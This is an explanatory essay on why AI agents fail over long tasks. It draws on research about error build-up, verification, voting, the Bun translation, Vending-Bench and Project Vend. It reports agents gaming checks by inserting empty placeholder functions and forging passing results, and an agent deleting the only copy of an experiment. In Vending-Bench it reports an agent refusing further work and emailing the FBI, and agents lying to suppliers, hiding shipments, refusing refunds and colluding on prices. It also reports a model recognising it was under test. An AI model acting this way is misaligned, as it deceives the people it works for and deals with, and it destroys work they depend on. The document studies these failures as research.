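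The error also affects their advice that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate alone. But at a given average error rate, less correlation would mean fewer perfect runs. The advice makes sense if a run can survive a few mistakes and developers reduce the correlation by teaching the agent to recover.

### Whether long failures are less coherent

Self-conditioning suggests that an agent will repeat a mistake consistently, but some research suggests that failures become more random as models work for longer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is the paper's term for the share of error that comes from variance. Using squared error on pass-or-fail results, the erratic agent from the ten test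 invoices has an error-incoherence of 0.8 and the uneven one has an error-incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When they grouped questions by how long the models reasoned about them, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions with longer reasoning. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that results grouped this way could have other explanations. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that questions that take more reasoning also tend to be harder.

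The researchers compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. They found the same pattern with the number of actions in coding tasks. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model that is unsure how to proceed might both reason for longer and give more varied answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for most models.

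The measure's name can also mislead, as another post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues. On a single pass-or-fail test, the squared-error version equals the success rate. An agent that passes 80 per cent of the time scores 0.8 and one that passes 20 per cent scores 0.2, so the better agent counts as more incoherent. A high score means that failures are hard to predict from one attempt to the next, not that the agent's behaviour within an attempt makes no sense.

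Khanal and colleagues tried to detect senseless behaviour within a run. They flagged a "meltdown" when an agent's last five tool calls were spread over unusually many tools, and found the highest rates, 19 and 13 per cent of the longest tasks, in two of the best models they tested. But an agent stuck in a loop with one tool would get the lowest possible score on this measure, while a capable agent that reads a file, searches the web and then runs a test could trigger it while working normally. The researchers had not yet checked the flags against runs that people had labelled.

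An agent can be consistent within a run but inconsistent between runs. If its first mistake is partly due to chance and it then builds on that mistake, each run can go wrong in a different way and stay wrong. Averaging several attempts reduces this variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed on science questions, but they note that this is impractical for real-world actions that cannot be undone. Those would include the firm's payments.

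### Whether long tasks are simply harder

An alternative to all these explanations is that long tasks may contain harder steps, which an agent would fail even if it started fresh at each one. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by someone who worked on METR's time horizons, says that long tasks tend to need more judgement, more specialised knowledge and better time management. It questions whether missing knowledge explains METR's results, and accepts that chance errors at each step are part of the explanation. It also lists self-conditioning and unfamiliar conditions, the latter because training tasks were probably far shorter than runs of 16 hours and tens of millions of tokens.

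*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) supports the idea that some decisions in long projects are inherently harder. It tested models on choices between options at a fork in a project, and accuracy fell when the right choice depended on work much further ahead. Each question involved a single choice, so a build-up of the model's own mistakes is unlikely to explain the drop. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models reasoned longest at the forks they most often got wrong, so they seem to have detected the difficulty without being able to resolve it.

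Comparing short tasks with long ones cannot separate these explanations, because difficulty, context length and past mistakes increase together. A better experiment would keep the step the same and change what comes before it. In the supplier accounts, testers could present the 600th invoice in four ways.

| What the agent has at invoice 600 | What a drop in accuracy from the row above would suggest |
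|---|---|
| A correct ledger and no history | (starting point) |
| A correct ledger and a long, correct history | The length of the context does harm |
| A correct ledger and an equally long history with the agent's own mistakes | Self-conditioning |
| The agent's own faulty ledger and the same history | Errors carried outside the context do harm |

The testers would then repeat the first row with the 10th invoice. If the agent does worse on the 600th invoice than on the 10th, even with a correct ledger and no history, the later work is harder. The testers would need many invoices at each position, and they would have to give the agent any facts from earlier work that each invoice depends on, or they would mistake missing information for difficulty.

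Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Sinha and colleagues' doctored histories correspond to the second and third rows, and the independent and continuous settings of *SWE-Milestone* resemble the first and the last. A drop in the second row would not show whether long contexts are inherently difficult or just rare in training. To find out, developers would have to train one of two copies of a model on much longer runs and test both again.

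## Noticing and undoing mistakes

An agent that makes mistakes can still be reliable if something catches them before they do harm. Detection means that the agent, the harness or a person registers that something has gone wrong. Recovery means that the task still ends correctly. There is both detection and recovery if the firm's agent types £1,480 instead of £1,840, the three-way match fails, and the agent rereads the invoice and corrects the entry. If a clerk spots a payment to the wrong company after the money has gone, and the company refuses to return it, there is detection without recovery. If the agent records a wrong due date on an invoice that the supplier later cancels, the mistake does no harm even though nobody noticed it. A silent failure is a failed run that ends with no visible sign that anything went wrong.

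Leaving harmless mistakes aside, let e be the chance of a mistake on one invoice, d the chance of detecting it in time, and r the chance of repairing a detected mistake. The failure rate per invoice is e × (1 − d × r). If e is 1 per cent, 900 invoices contain nine mistakes on average. With no detection or repair, halving e would leave 4.5 failures. Keeping e at 1 per cent but raising both d and r from zero to 90 per cent would leave 1.7. If the firm detects 90 per cent of mistakes but can repair only a fifth of those, 7.4 failures remain.

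### What agents did after their first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs. An agent used a computer through a command-line terminal in 1,851 runs, fixed reported problems in real software in 565, and analysed biological data in 102. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution, so opening the wrong file just to read it would not count.

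| | Agent solved the task | Agent did not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found no mistaken step | 808 runs | 588 runs |
| Annotators found a first mistake | 343 runs | 779 runs |

Agents recovered in 343 of the 1,122 runs that contained a first mistake, or about 31 per cent. Three in ten successful runs contained a mistake, and the p^t formula would have counted all of them as failures. The 588 failures without a mistaken step are harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues describe them as building up gradually, so better detection of single mistakes might not prevent them.

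Language models then read each agent's later reasoning to judge whether the agent had noticed the first mistake. In 38.5 per cent of the runs that went wrong, the agent never acknowledged it. Agents that did were usually reacting to an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In 13.7 per cent of the runs, the agent failed to notice the mistake, carried on and never recovered.

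Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software engineering, agents recovered in 76 per cent of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In computer use, they recovered in 18 per cent of the runs where they noticed and 16 per cent of those where they didn't. One possible reason is that serious mistakes are both easier to notice and harder to repair, which would hide some of the benefit of noticing. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and detection directional because the samples are smaller than those behind their other results.

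### Why coding agents recovered more often

After a first mistake, coding agents still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for computer-use agents. The overall rate of 30.5 per cent mainly reflects computer use, which accounted for 829 of the 1,122 runs with a mistake.

In their reasoning, the coding agents overlooked the mistake in 76 per cent of cases, while computer-use agents usually noticed theirs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. A coding agent can run the project's tests, which can reveal a mistake it overlooked and confirm the repair. An agent setting up a server through a terminal can see that a command failed and try something else, but it may have no test that shows whether the server now does what the task requires.

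This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it directly. The two domains also differ in how hard the tasks are and when the first mistake occurs. Among the failed runs the researchers selected for a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 14 in coding and step 7 in computer use. A direct experiment would give the same agent the same coding tasks with and without access to the tests.

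### Wrong steps in a row, and damage behind a passing score

After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time in coding and 5.3 per cent in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4 and 58.1 per cent, about 11 to 14 times as high. Self-conditioning could contribute, but so could pooling easy and hard runs, because hard runs contain more wrong steps throughout.

Most streaks of wrong steps were short. If the chance of a wrong step depends only on the step before, a streak lasts 1.7 steps on average in coding and 2.4 in computer use. An agent soon returns to steps that are reasonable in themselves, but those steps may rely on a false belief or a damaged file.

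This helps to explain why so many failures look normal at the end. In about 84 per cent of the failed coding and computer-use runs, annotators had labelled the last step correct. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent. Their definition includes failed runs with no mistaken step at all, and a person inspecting the result might still find something wrong even when the last step was correct.

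An agent can also pass a task while causing damage. In one run, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the run still counted as solved. In the first section's notation, the agent met G, the condition on the final state, but broke I, the conditions that had to hold throughout the run.

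An audit by language models found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. None was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. The annotators labelled more than half of them as correct steps, since an action can advance the task and still destroy something unrelated. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs (0.3 to 1.2 per cent) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. Such cases are rare, but a firm that checks only whether tasks were completed would miss all of them.

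### Evidence that agents ignored

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, looking for the information that could have stopped the failure. In 88 of these runs, which involved answering questions, the earliest fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72 per cent), the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in 7 of those runs. In 60 of the 68 (88 per cent), an agent had the evidence in its input but did not use it. In 41 of these 60 runs, agents never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

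An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents retried or changed their plans in 34, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error, so the same loop returned in a different form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, which a restored agent would have followed again.

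The sample contains only failed runs, and an agent that repaired its error would probably have succeeded, so selection alone could produce a repair rate close to zero. Rahman and colleagues included successful runs and found recovery in nearly a third of the runs with a mistake. Another limitation of Wang and colleagues' study is that the annotator was a language model, Claude, and they had no measure of its agreement with human annotators on the same fields. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude said the error originated with the step that people had earlier marked as decisive. These were within one step of each other in 59 per cent of the 88 runs, although the two labels don't mean quite the same thing.

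They also ran a text search, which needed no annotator, through 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One and found that the model provider's content filter had ended 26 of them with an error. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. No model was running by that point, so a better model would not have caught the problem.

### Why a second look is often not enough

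An obvious remedy is self-correction, in which the agent checks its own work. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, to support the view that a verifier adds little if it has the same information as the worker. Models have improved since then, and the thinking models tested by Sinha and colleagues resisted their own wrong answers, but those models had all the information they needed to redo the sum.

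A check helps when it brings in evidence the agent has not used, whether the agent or something else carries it out. In the supplier accounts, if the harness prompts the agent to confirm that the unpaid supplier's invoice is missing, the agent may repeat its search by name and become more confident in the wrong answer. Searching the whole ledger by invoice number would find the entry under the other company.

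Wang and colleagues estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have applied to the error in 74 per cent of the failed runs, and checking the agent's beliefs against its environment in 43 per cent. Nobody reran the tasks with these checks in place, so the figures don't measure how many failures the checks would have prevented.

### Judges and a small trained verifier

An independent judge is useful only if it can recognise a mistake. Rahman and colleagues gave the runs to six leading models and asked each to name the step with the first mistake. Each model found it in fewer than a third of the failed coding or computer-use runs. The table shows three of the six models. Its last column is calculated from the published scores and the number of runs.

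| Judge | Found the first mistake, coding | Found the first mistake, computer use | Failed coding runs it flagged | Correct coding runs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 82% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 32% | 17% |

The judges often came close to the step where the first mistake occurred. If an answer within three steps counts as right, GPT-5.5's score on coding rises from 22 to 49 per cent. The judges did better on the biology runs, which were much shorter, and the best judge found the first mistake in 63 per cent of the failed ones.

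The scores make deciding whether a run failed at all look easier than it is. The usual score, F1, combines the share of flagged runs that really failed with the share of failures that the judge flagged. About half of the coding runs in the benchmark had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would get an F1 of 67.5 per cent. Only GPT-5.5 did better, with 69.9 per cent, and it wrongly flagged more than half of the correct coding runs, which a team relying on it would have to review.

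The researchers then trained Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled coding and computer-use runs. Scout first learned to imitate step-by-step analyses from a larger model that had seen the correct labels. It then wrote its own analyses and received a reward when they matched the labels. For failed runs, most of the reward was the share of correct steps that Scout recognised multiplied by the share of wrong steps it recognised. This product is zero if Scout calls every step correct, whereas an average of the two shares would be 0.5.

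To see whether this improved results, Rahman and colleagues had Scout choose among several finished attempts at each task:

| Test | Single attempt | Scout chooses | Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer use) | 81.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 75.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% |

The single attempts in the table are by Claude Opus 4.6. Using Scout to choose between runs raised success from 50.1 to 53.2 per cent on the biology tasks, a domain it was not trained on. The results suggest that a small specialised model can judge runs at least as well as a large general one, but the margins are modest. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Scout's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, choosing with an older Gemini model gave 77.4 per cent success, three tasks behind Scout.

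Picking one of several completed runs also does not repair a run that went wrong. The harness has to complete the task several times and hold back every result until the verifier picks one, so the method, like pass@k, works for writing programs but not for making payments. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could stop a run as soon as it goes wrong, but they have not yet shown this.

### A million steps without a mistake

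The clearest evidence that long work can be made reliable comes from a puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, completed all of them correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. For each move, the system works as follows:

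1. It gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.
3. It keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes, with k set to 3. Only then does it pass the new position to the next call.

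Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and, as the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. The vote then picks the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake.

| Votes ahead (k) | A single answer is right 99.9% of the time | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | almost nil | almost nil | almost nil |
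| 2 | 35% | almost nil | almost nil |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | almost nil |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98.9% | almost nil |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time would make about 1,000 mistakes on its own, but would probably make none if each answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. This takes about three calls per move. The required lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of moves, so a longer puzzle needs only slightly more calls per move.

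The steps have to be small because the system compares answers by exact match. If each call produced 1,000 moves, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, nearly every answer would contain a mistake and hardly any two would match. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, solving the puzzle would then cost roughly 20,000 times as much as with one move per call.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong one. If each call has a 40 per cent chance of being right and there is only one wrong alternative, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct move to 23 per cent. Finally, mistakes have to vary from one call to the next. When the researchers tried 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times, although one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

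Few jobs are as convenient as this puzzle. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance, and the model needs no record of the past beyond the current positions of the 20 disks. They acknowledge that a conventional program can also solve the puzzle, and they chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan. The result shows that a large number of steps does not by itself make failure likely.

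### When the votes agree on a wrong answer

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried one-move calls with voting on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two groups of n pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves. With the model o4-mini, the method broke down beyond n = 11, which takes only 143 moves.

The model was nearly perfect on most moves, but from n = 12 onwards it got a few wrong more than half the time. On those moves it tended to give the same wrong answer, so extra votes confirmed the mistake. Since each call received only the current position, no later call could correct it.

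Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, applies when the one-move answers disagree. The model then works out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and the one before it, and the system chooses the current move by a vote across these longer sequences. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. LEAD allowed o4-mini to solve puzzles up to n = 13, or 195 moves. But if all the one-move answers agree, the system accepts them without looking ahead, so it misses any mistake they share.

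The firm's agent could make that kind of mistake with two suppliers whose names are nearly the same. Three copies of the model might all pick the wrong supplier. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so mixing models in the vote might help. A safer check would be a program that compares the bank account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier's record.

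### Translating Bun in eleven days

The other strong counterexample comes from a real piece of software, Bun, which is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its developers originally wrote most of it in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate it into Rust, another programming language, in 11 days in May 2026. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimates a small team would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, so this is not an independent account.

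Over the 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, which divided the project into small tasks for up to 64 agents at a time, so no single agent worked for the whole period. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or fixed code, two others reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled but would have freed memory that another part of the program still needed.

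| Stage | Feedback on mistakes |
|---|---|
| Translating 1,448 files | Two reviewers checked each translation against written rules and the original's behaviour |
| Getting the code to compile | The compiler listed about 16,000 errors for agents to work through |
| Getting the program to run | Each command that crashed left a report showing where |
| Matching the old program | A test suite with about a million checks |

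Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, not Zig, so agents could run them unchanged on the new version. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls this a crucial enabling factor. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. The whole suite later passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

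Sumner also did a good deal of work himself. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours settling the translation rules with the model. He then tried the process on three files before starting the full translation, and he monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the full translation, agents started running version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands in the workflow.

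Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. The compiler's feedback was accurate and easy to get, but it covered only whether the code compiled. Agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours. When something went wrong, he generally changed the process that produced the code instead of repairing the code by hand.

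The Rust version shipped in Bun 1.4, according to Bun's announcement, and Willison found signs in July that Anthropic was already using it in Claude Code. The company Prisma ran it in production and reported that it behaved better than the previous stable release under the conditions that mattered to Prisma's service. Prisma also warned that the translated code still needed review, and that someone had to audit the parts marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee correct memory use.

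### Cheap and trustworthy feedback

At every stage, agents in both successful projects could constantly check their work and get feedback reliable enough to act on. In the Towers of Hanoi, a few extra calls exposed nearly every mistake because the mistakes rarely coincided. In the Bun project, the compiler, the reviewers and the tests each caught problems that the others missed. Many of the computer-use agents detected that something was wrong but had no comparable way to check whether they had fixed it.

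Both successes also had an exact standard of correctness, and nothing took effect outside the project until the checks were complete, so comparing them with the failures can't show how much of the difference comes from feedback. The setbacks within the successful methods are stronger evidence of feedback's role. Voting worked for a million moves when mistakes were independent, but broke down within 200 when the model kept repeating the same mistake. The compiler helped agents fix thousands of errors, but it also accepted empty functions. In each case feedback was still easy to get but no longer reliable, and the method failed until someone added a different check.

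Feedback is also untrustworthy if the agent can fake it. Rahman and colleagues found runs in which agents had invented results or forged a passing check, mostly on open-ended tasks with no automatic check. The firm should therefore keep its checks where the agent can't alter them.

The supplier accounts fall between the two groups, because some of the work has good feedback and some has almost none.

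| Work | Possible check | When the firm learns of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Entering an amount | A program compares it with the order and the goods received | At once |
| Choosing the supplier | A program compares the account number on the invoice with the supplier's record | At once, if the record is up to date |
| Keeping the ledger complete | A clerk or program compares it with the supplier's monthly statement | Up to a month later, perhaps after payment |
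| Settling a dispute over damaged goods | A person reads the correspondence and decides | Perhaps never |

The firm could delegate the first two jobs for long stretches even to an agent that makes occasional mistakes, as long as a failed check blocks the payment. Supplier statements are good evidence because they come from outside the firm, but one may arrive only after the firm has paid a stranger and has to ask for the money back. If an agent concedes too much in a dispute over damaged goods, it may never find out, because an overpaid supplier has no reason to complain.

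## Agents left running for days or months

The translation of Bun took eleven days, and the agents could stop once the tests passed. The work on the supplier accounts has no such endpoint. The firm closes the ledger every month, but the agent keeps working from the same supplier records and notes, so no final check covers everything it has done.

An agent that runs for months also accumulates commitments. By week ten it may have promised one supplier payment by Friday, held back part of another's bill over damaged goods, and told a clerk that it would chase a missing credit note. It won't find any of this in the next invoice. Suppliers also merge and tax rates change, so a note that was true when the agent saved it can become false without anyone making a mistake. Rare events become more likely over a long run. An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening on any given day has about a 60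 per cent chance of happening at least once in three months, but a one-day trial will almost certainly miss it. The agent must also follow standing rules, such as checking new bank details by telephone, even when they first apply weeks after it received them.

All this makes a late failure hard to interpret. Suppose the agent accepts false bank details in week six. Its context or notes may have deteriorated by then, in which case only a long trial could have revealed the problem. Or the first fraudulent email may have arrived that week, and the agent would have made the same mistake on its first day. In that case, the firm could have found the weakness in an afternoon by sending the agent a fake email.

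### A vending machine in simulation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests sustained work made up of easy decisions by putting agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. It finds wholesalers through web search, orders from them by email, and instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a program calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weekday, the season and the weather. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

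Most runs used about 25 million tokens, or roughly 12,500 per message. Few messages are close to that long, so most of the total is probably recent history that the model processed again at each step. The message count of 2,000 is a better measure of how much the agent had to do.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the task once, for five hours. The table gives some of the results.

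| | Average final net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. o3-mini, whose average was less than half of Sonnet's, did so in four of five, although a difference of one run means little. The final sums also understate how bad the worst runs were. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing but finished ahead of the average result of four other models, because an agent that does nothing loses only $2 a day.

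Many of the failures began with the same small misunderstanding. A wholesaler's email gave a delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, though they might not come until later in the day. When the second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine, a person would have checked again that afternoon.

In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Sonnet made this mistake and also misstated the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales. It looked for a support team that didn't exist, announced that the business had closed, and treated the next $2 fee as theft. It then emailed a report of financial crime to the FBI and refused every further prompt to continue. o3-mini's worst run started with the same mistake about a delivery. It later began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300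 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, then sent the wholesaler daily legal threats.

An agent could make the initial mistake on its first delivery, so the length of the run did not cause it. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five runs failed within a few days without a single sale. A longer run has more deliveries, so the agent has more chances to make the mistake and then hundreds of messages in which to make it worse. A bounded test with one afternoon delivery would have exposed the weakness, but not the emails to the FBI. More time occasionally helped an agent recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure by message 245, but some 800 messages later it noticed that its goods had been delivered and started selling again.

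### Whether a full context explains the failures

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because their context had filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the history first reached 30,000 tokens. Sonnet kept selling for about 51 days after that point, while Haiku stopped 24 days before it. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't be the only explanation.

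The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its context until day 111. Its average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even that would not show that a full context causes failure, because a model that uses few messages per simulated day takes more days both to fill its context and to reach any given number of decisions.

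In a separate, more informative comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more history. More text in the context may therefore worsen performance well before the context is full, much as the irrelevant prose did in Serval's ledger task.

Removing the daily fee did not raise GPT-4o mini's sales, because without it the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. o3-mini also spent long periods doing little except waiting, and all the main models used their tools less after about 120 days. Part of that decline occurred because fewer runs were still active by then. The rest could be an effect of run length, but five runs per model are too few to tell.

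### A simulated year, with dishonest suppliers

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, has since made a longer and less orderly version of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which agents run the business for a year, taking 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries come late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders, and their only score is the final bank balance.

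The table combines the leaderboard with results for three newer models, published in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Model | Balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
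| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Agents can now make simple decisions for a year without deteriorating. Andon Labs reports that the top models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year, so the best runs no longer include long spells of waiting or abandoned businesses. The clearer scoring rule and the reminders may explain some of the improvement, since the harness changed along with the models. Scores from the benchmark's two versions are also not comparable, because the first version counted unsold stock and its runs usually covered far fewer days.

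Some of the early weaknesses have come back in newer models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Opus models, fell for fraudulent suppliers, and failed in ways typical of much weaker models. A firm that moves its agent to a newer model therefore can't assume it will last as well as the old one. An average over six runs is also a poor guide to rare collapses. A model that gets through all six without one could still have a true collapse rate as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

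The top score is also well below what Andon Labs estimates is possible. *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the company's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra made a quarter of that. The estimate doesn't show how much a typical shopkeeper would earn.

In *AutoVend* (2026), a harder successor, the agent runs a network of machines from a shared warehouse and pays for every restocking visit. The paper reports that four of five language-model agents did worse than a set of fixed rules for controlling stock. For stock control, the firm would do better to let the agent call an ordinary program than to rely on the agent's judgement every day for a year.

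### Profitable runs that break the rules

An agent can stay organised all year and still be undependable. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged those amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refused refunds to customers.

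The test scores only the final bank balance, which doesn't show any of this. There is no penalty for breaking rules along the way, and an agent that refuses a justified refund ends the year with more money. A firm that chooses an agent by its score could pick one that treats suppliers in a way the firm would never allow from an employee.

An agent can lie early in a run, as Opus 5.5 did when it sent a supplier false prices on day 6 of one run. Run length matters more when an agent records a decision in its notes, because later steps can follow the decision without reconsidering it. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Conduct can also improve between versions. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against rival agents, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

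Another difficulty with a year-long simulation is that the agent may recognise it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 identified the test and recalled from the published paper how the program calculates sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Its caution in the test may be weak evidence of how it would run a real shop, and the results would be even harder to interpret if a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

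### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, also had an agent named Claudius run a real shop. It sold snacks and other goods to staff at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius at first lost money, gave steep discounts when staff goaded it, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

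Anthropic's report on the first phase, from June 2025, covers about a month of trading by Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Each mistake concerned a single sale, so a set of short tests about pricing could have caught them without a month of trading.

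The discounts are a better example of a failure that only shows up over time. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff and so qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced it would stop giving discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. If a test had ended with the announcement, the correction would have looked successful.

Claudius's claim to be human is harder to classify. The episode began when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. It returned to normal after wrongly concluding that it had been the target of an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not say what triggered the episode. Nobody has rerun that month from the same starting point, so it is unclear whether the length of the run caused the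 episode or only gave a rare event time to occur.

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the companies changed several things at once. They moved Claudius to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. They gave it records of its customers and of what each item had cost, better web search, and a second agent to act as its chief executive. They also required it to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

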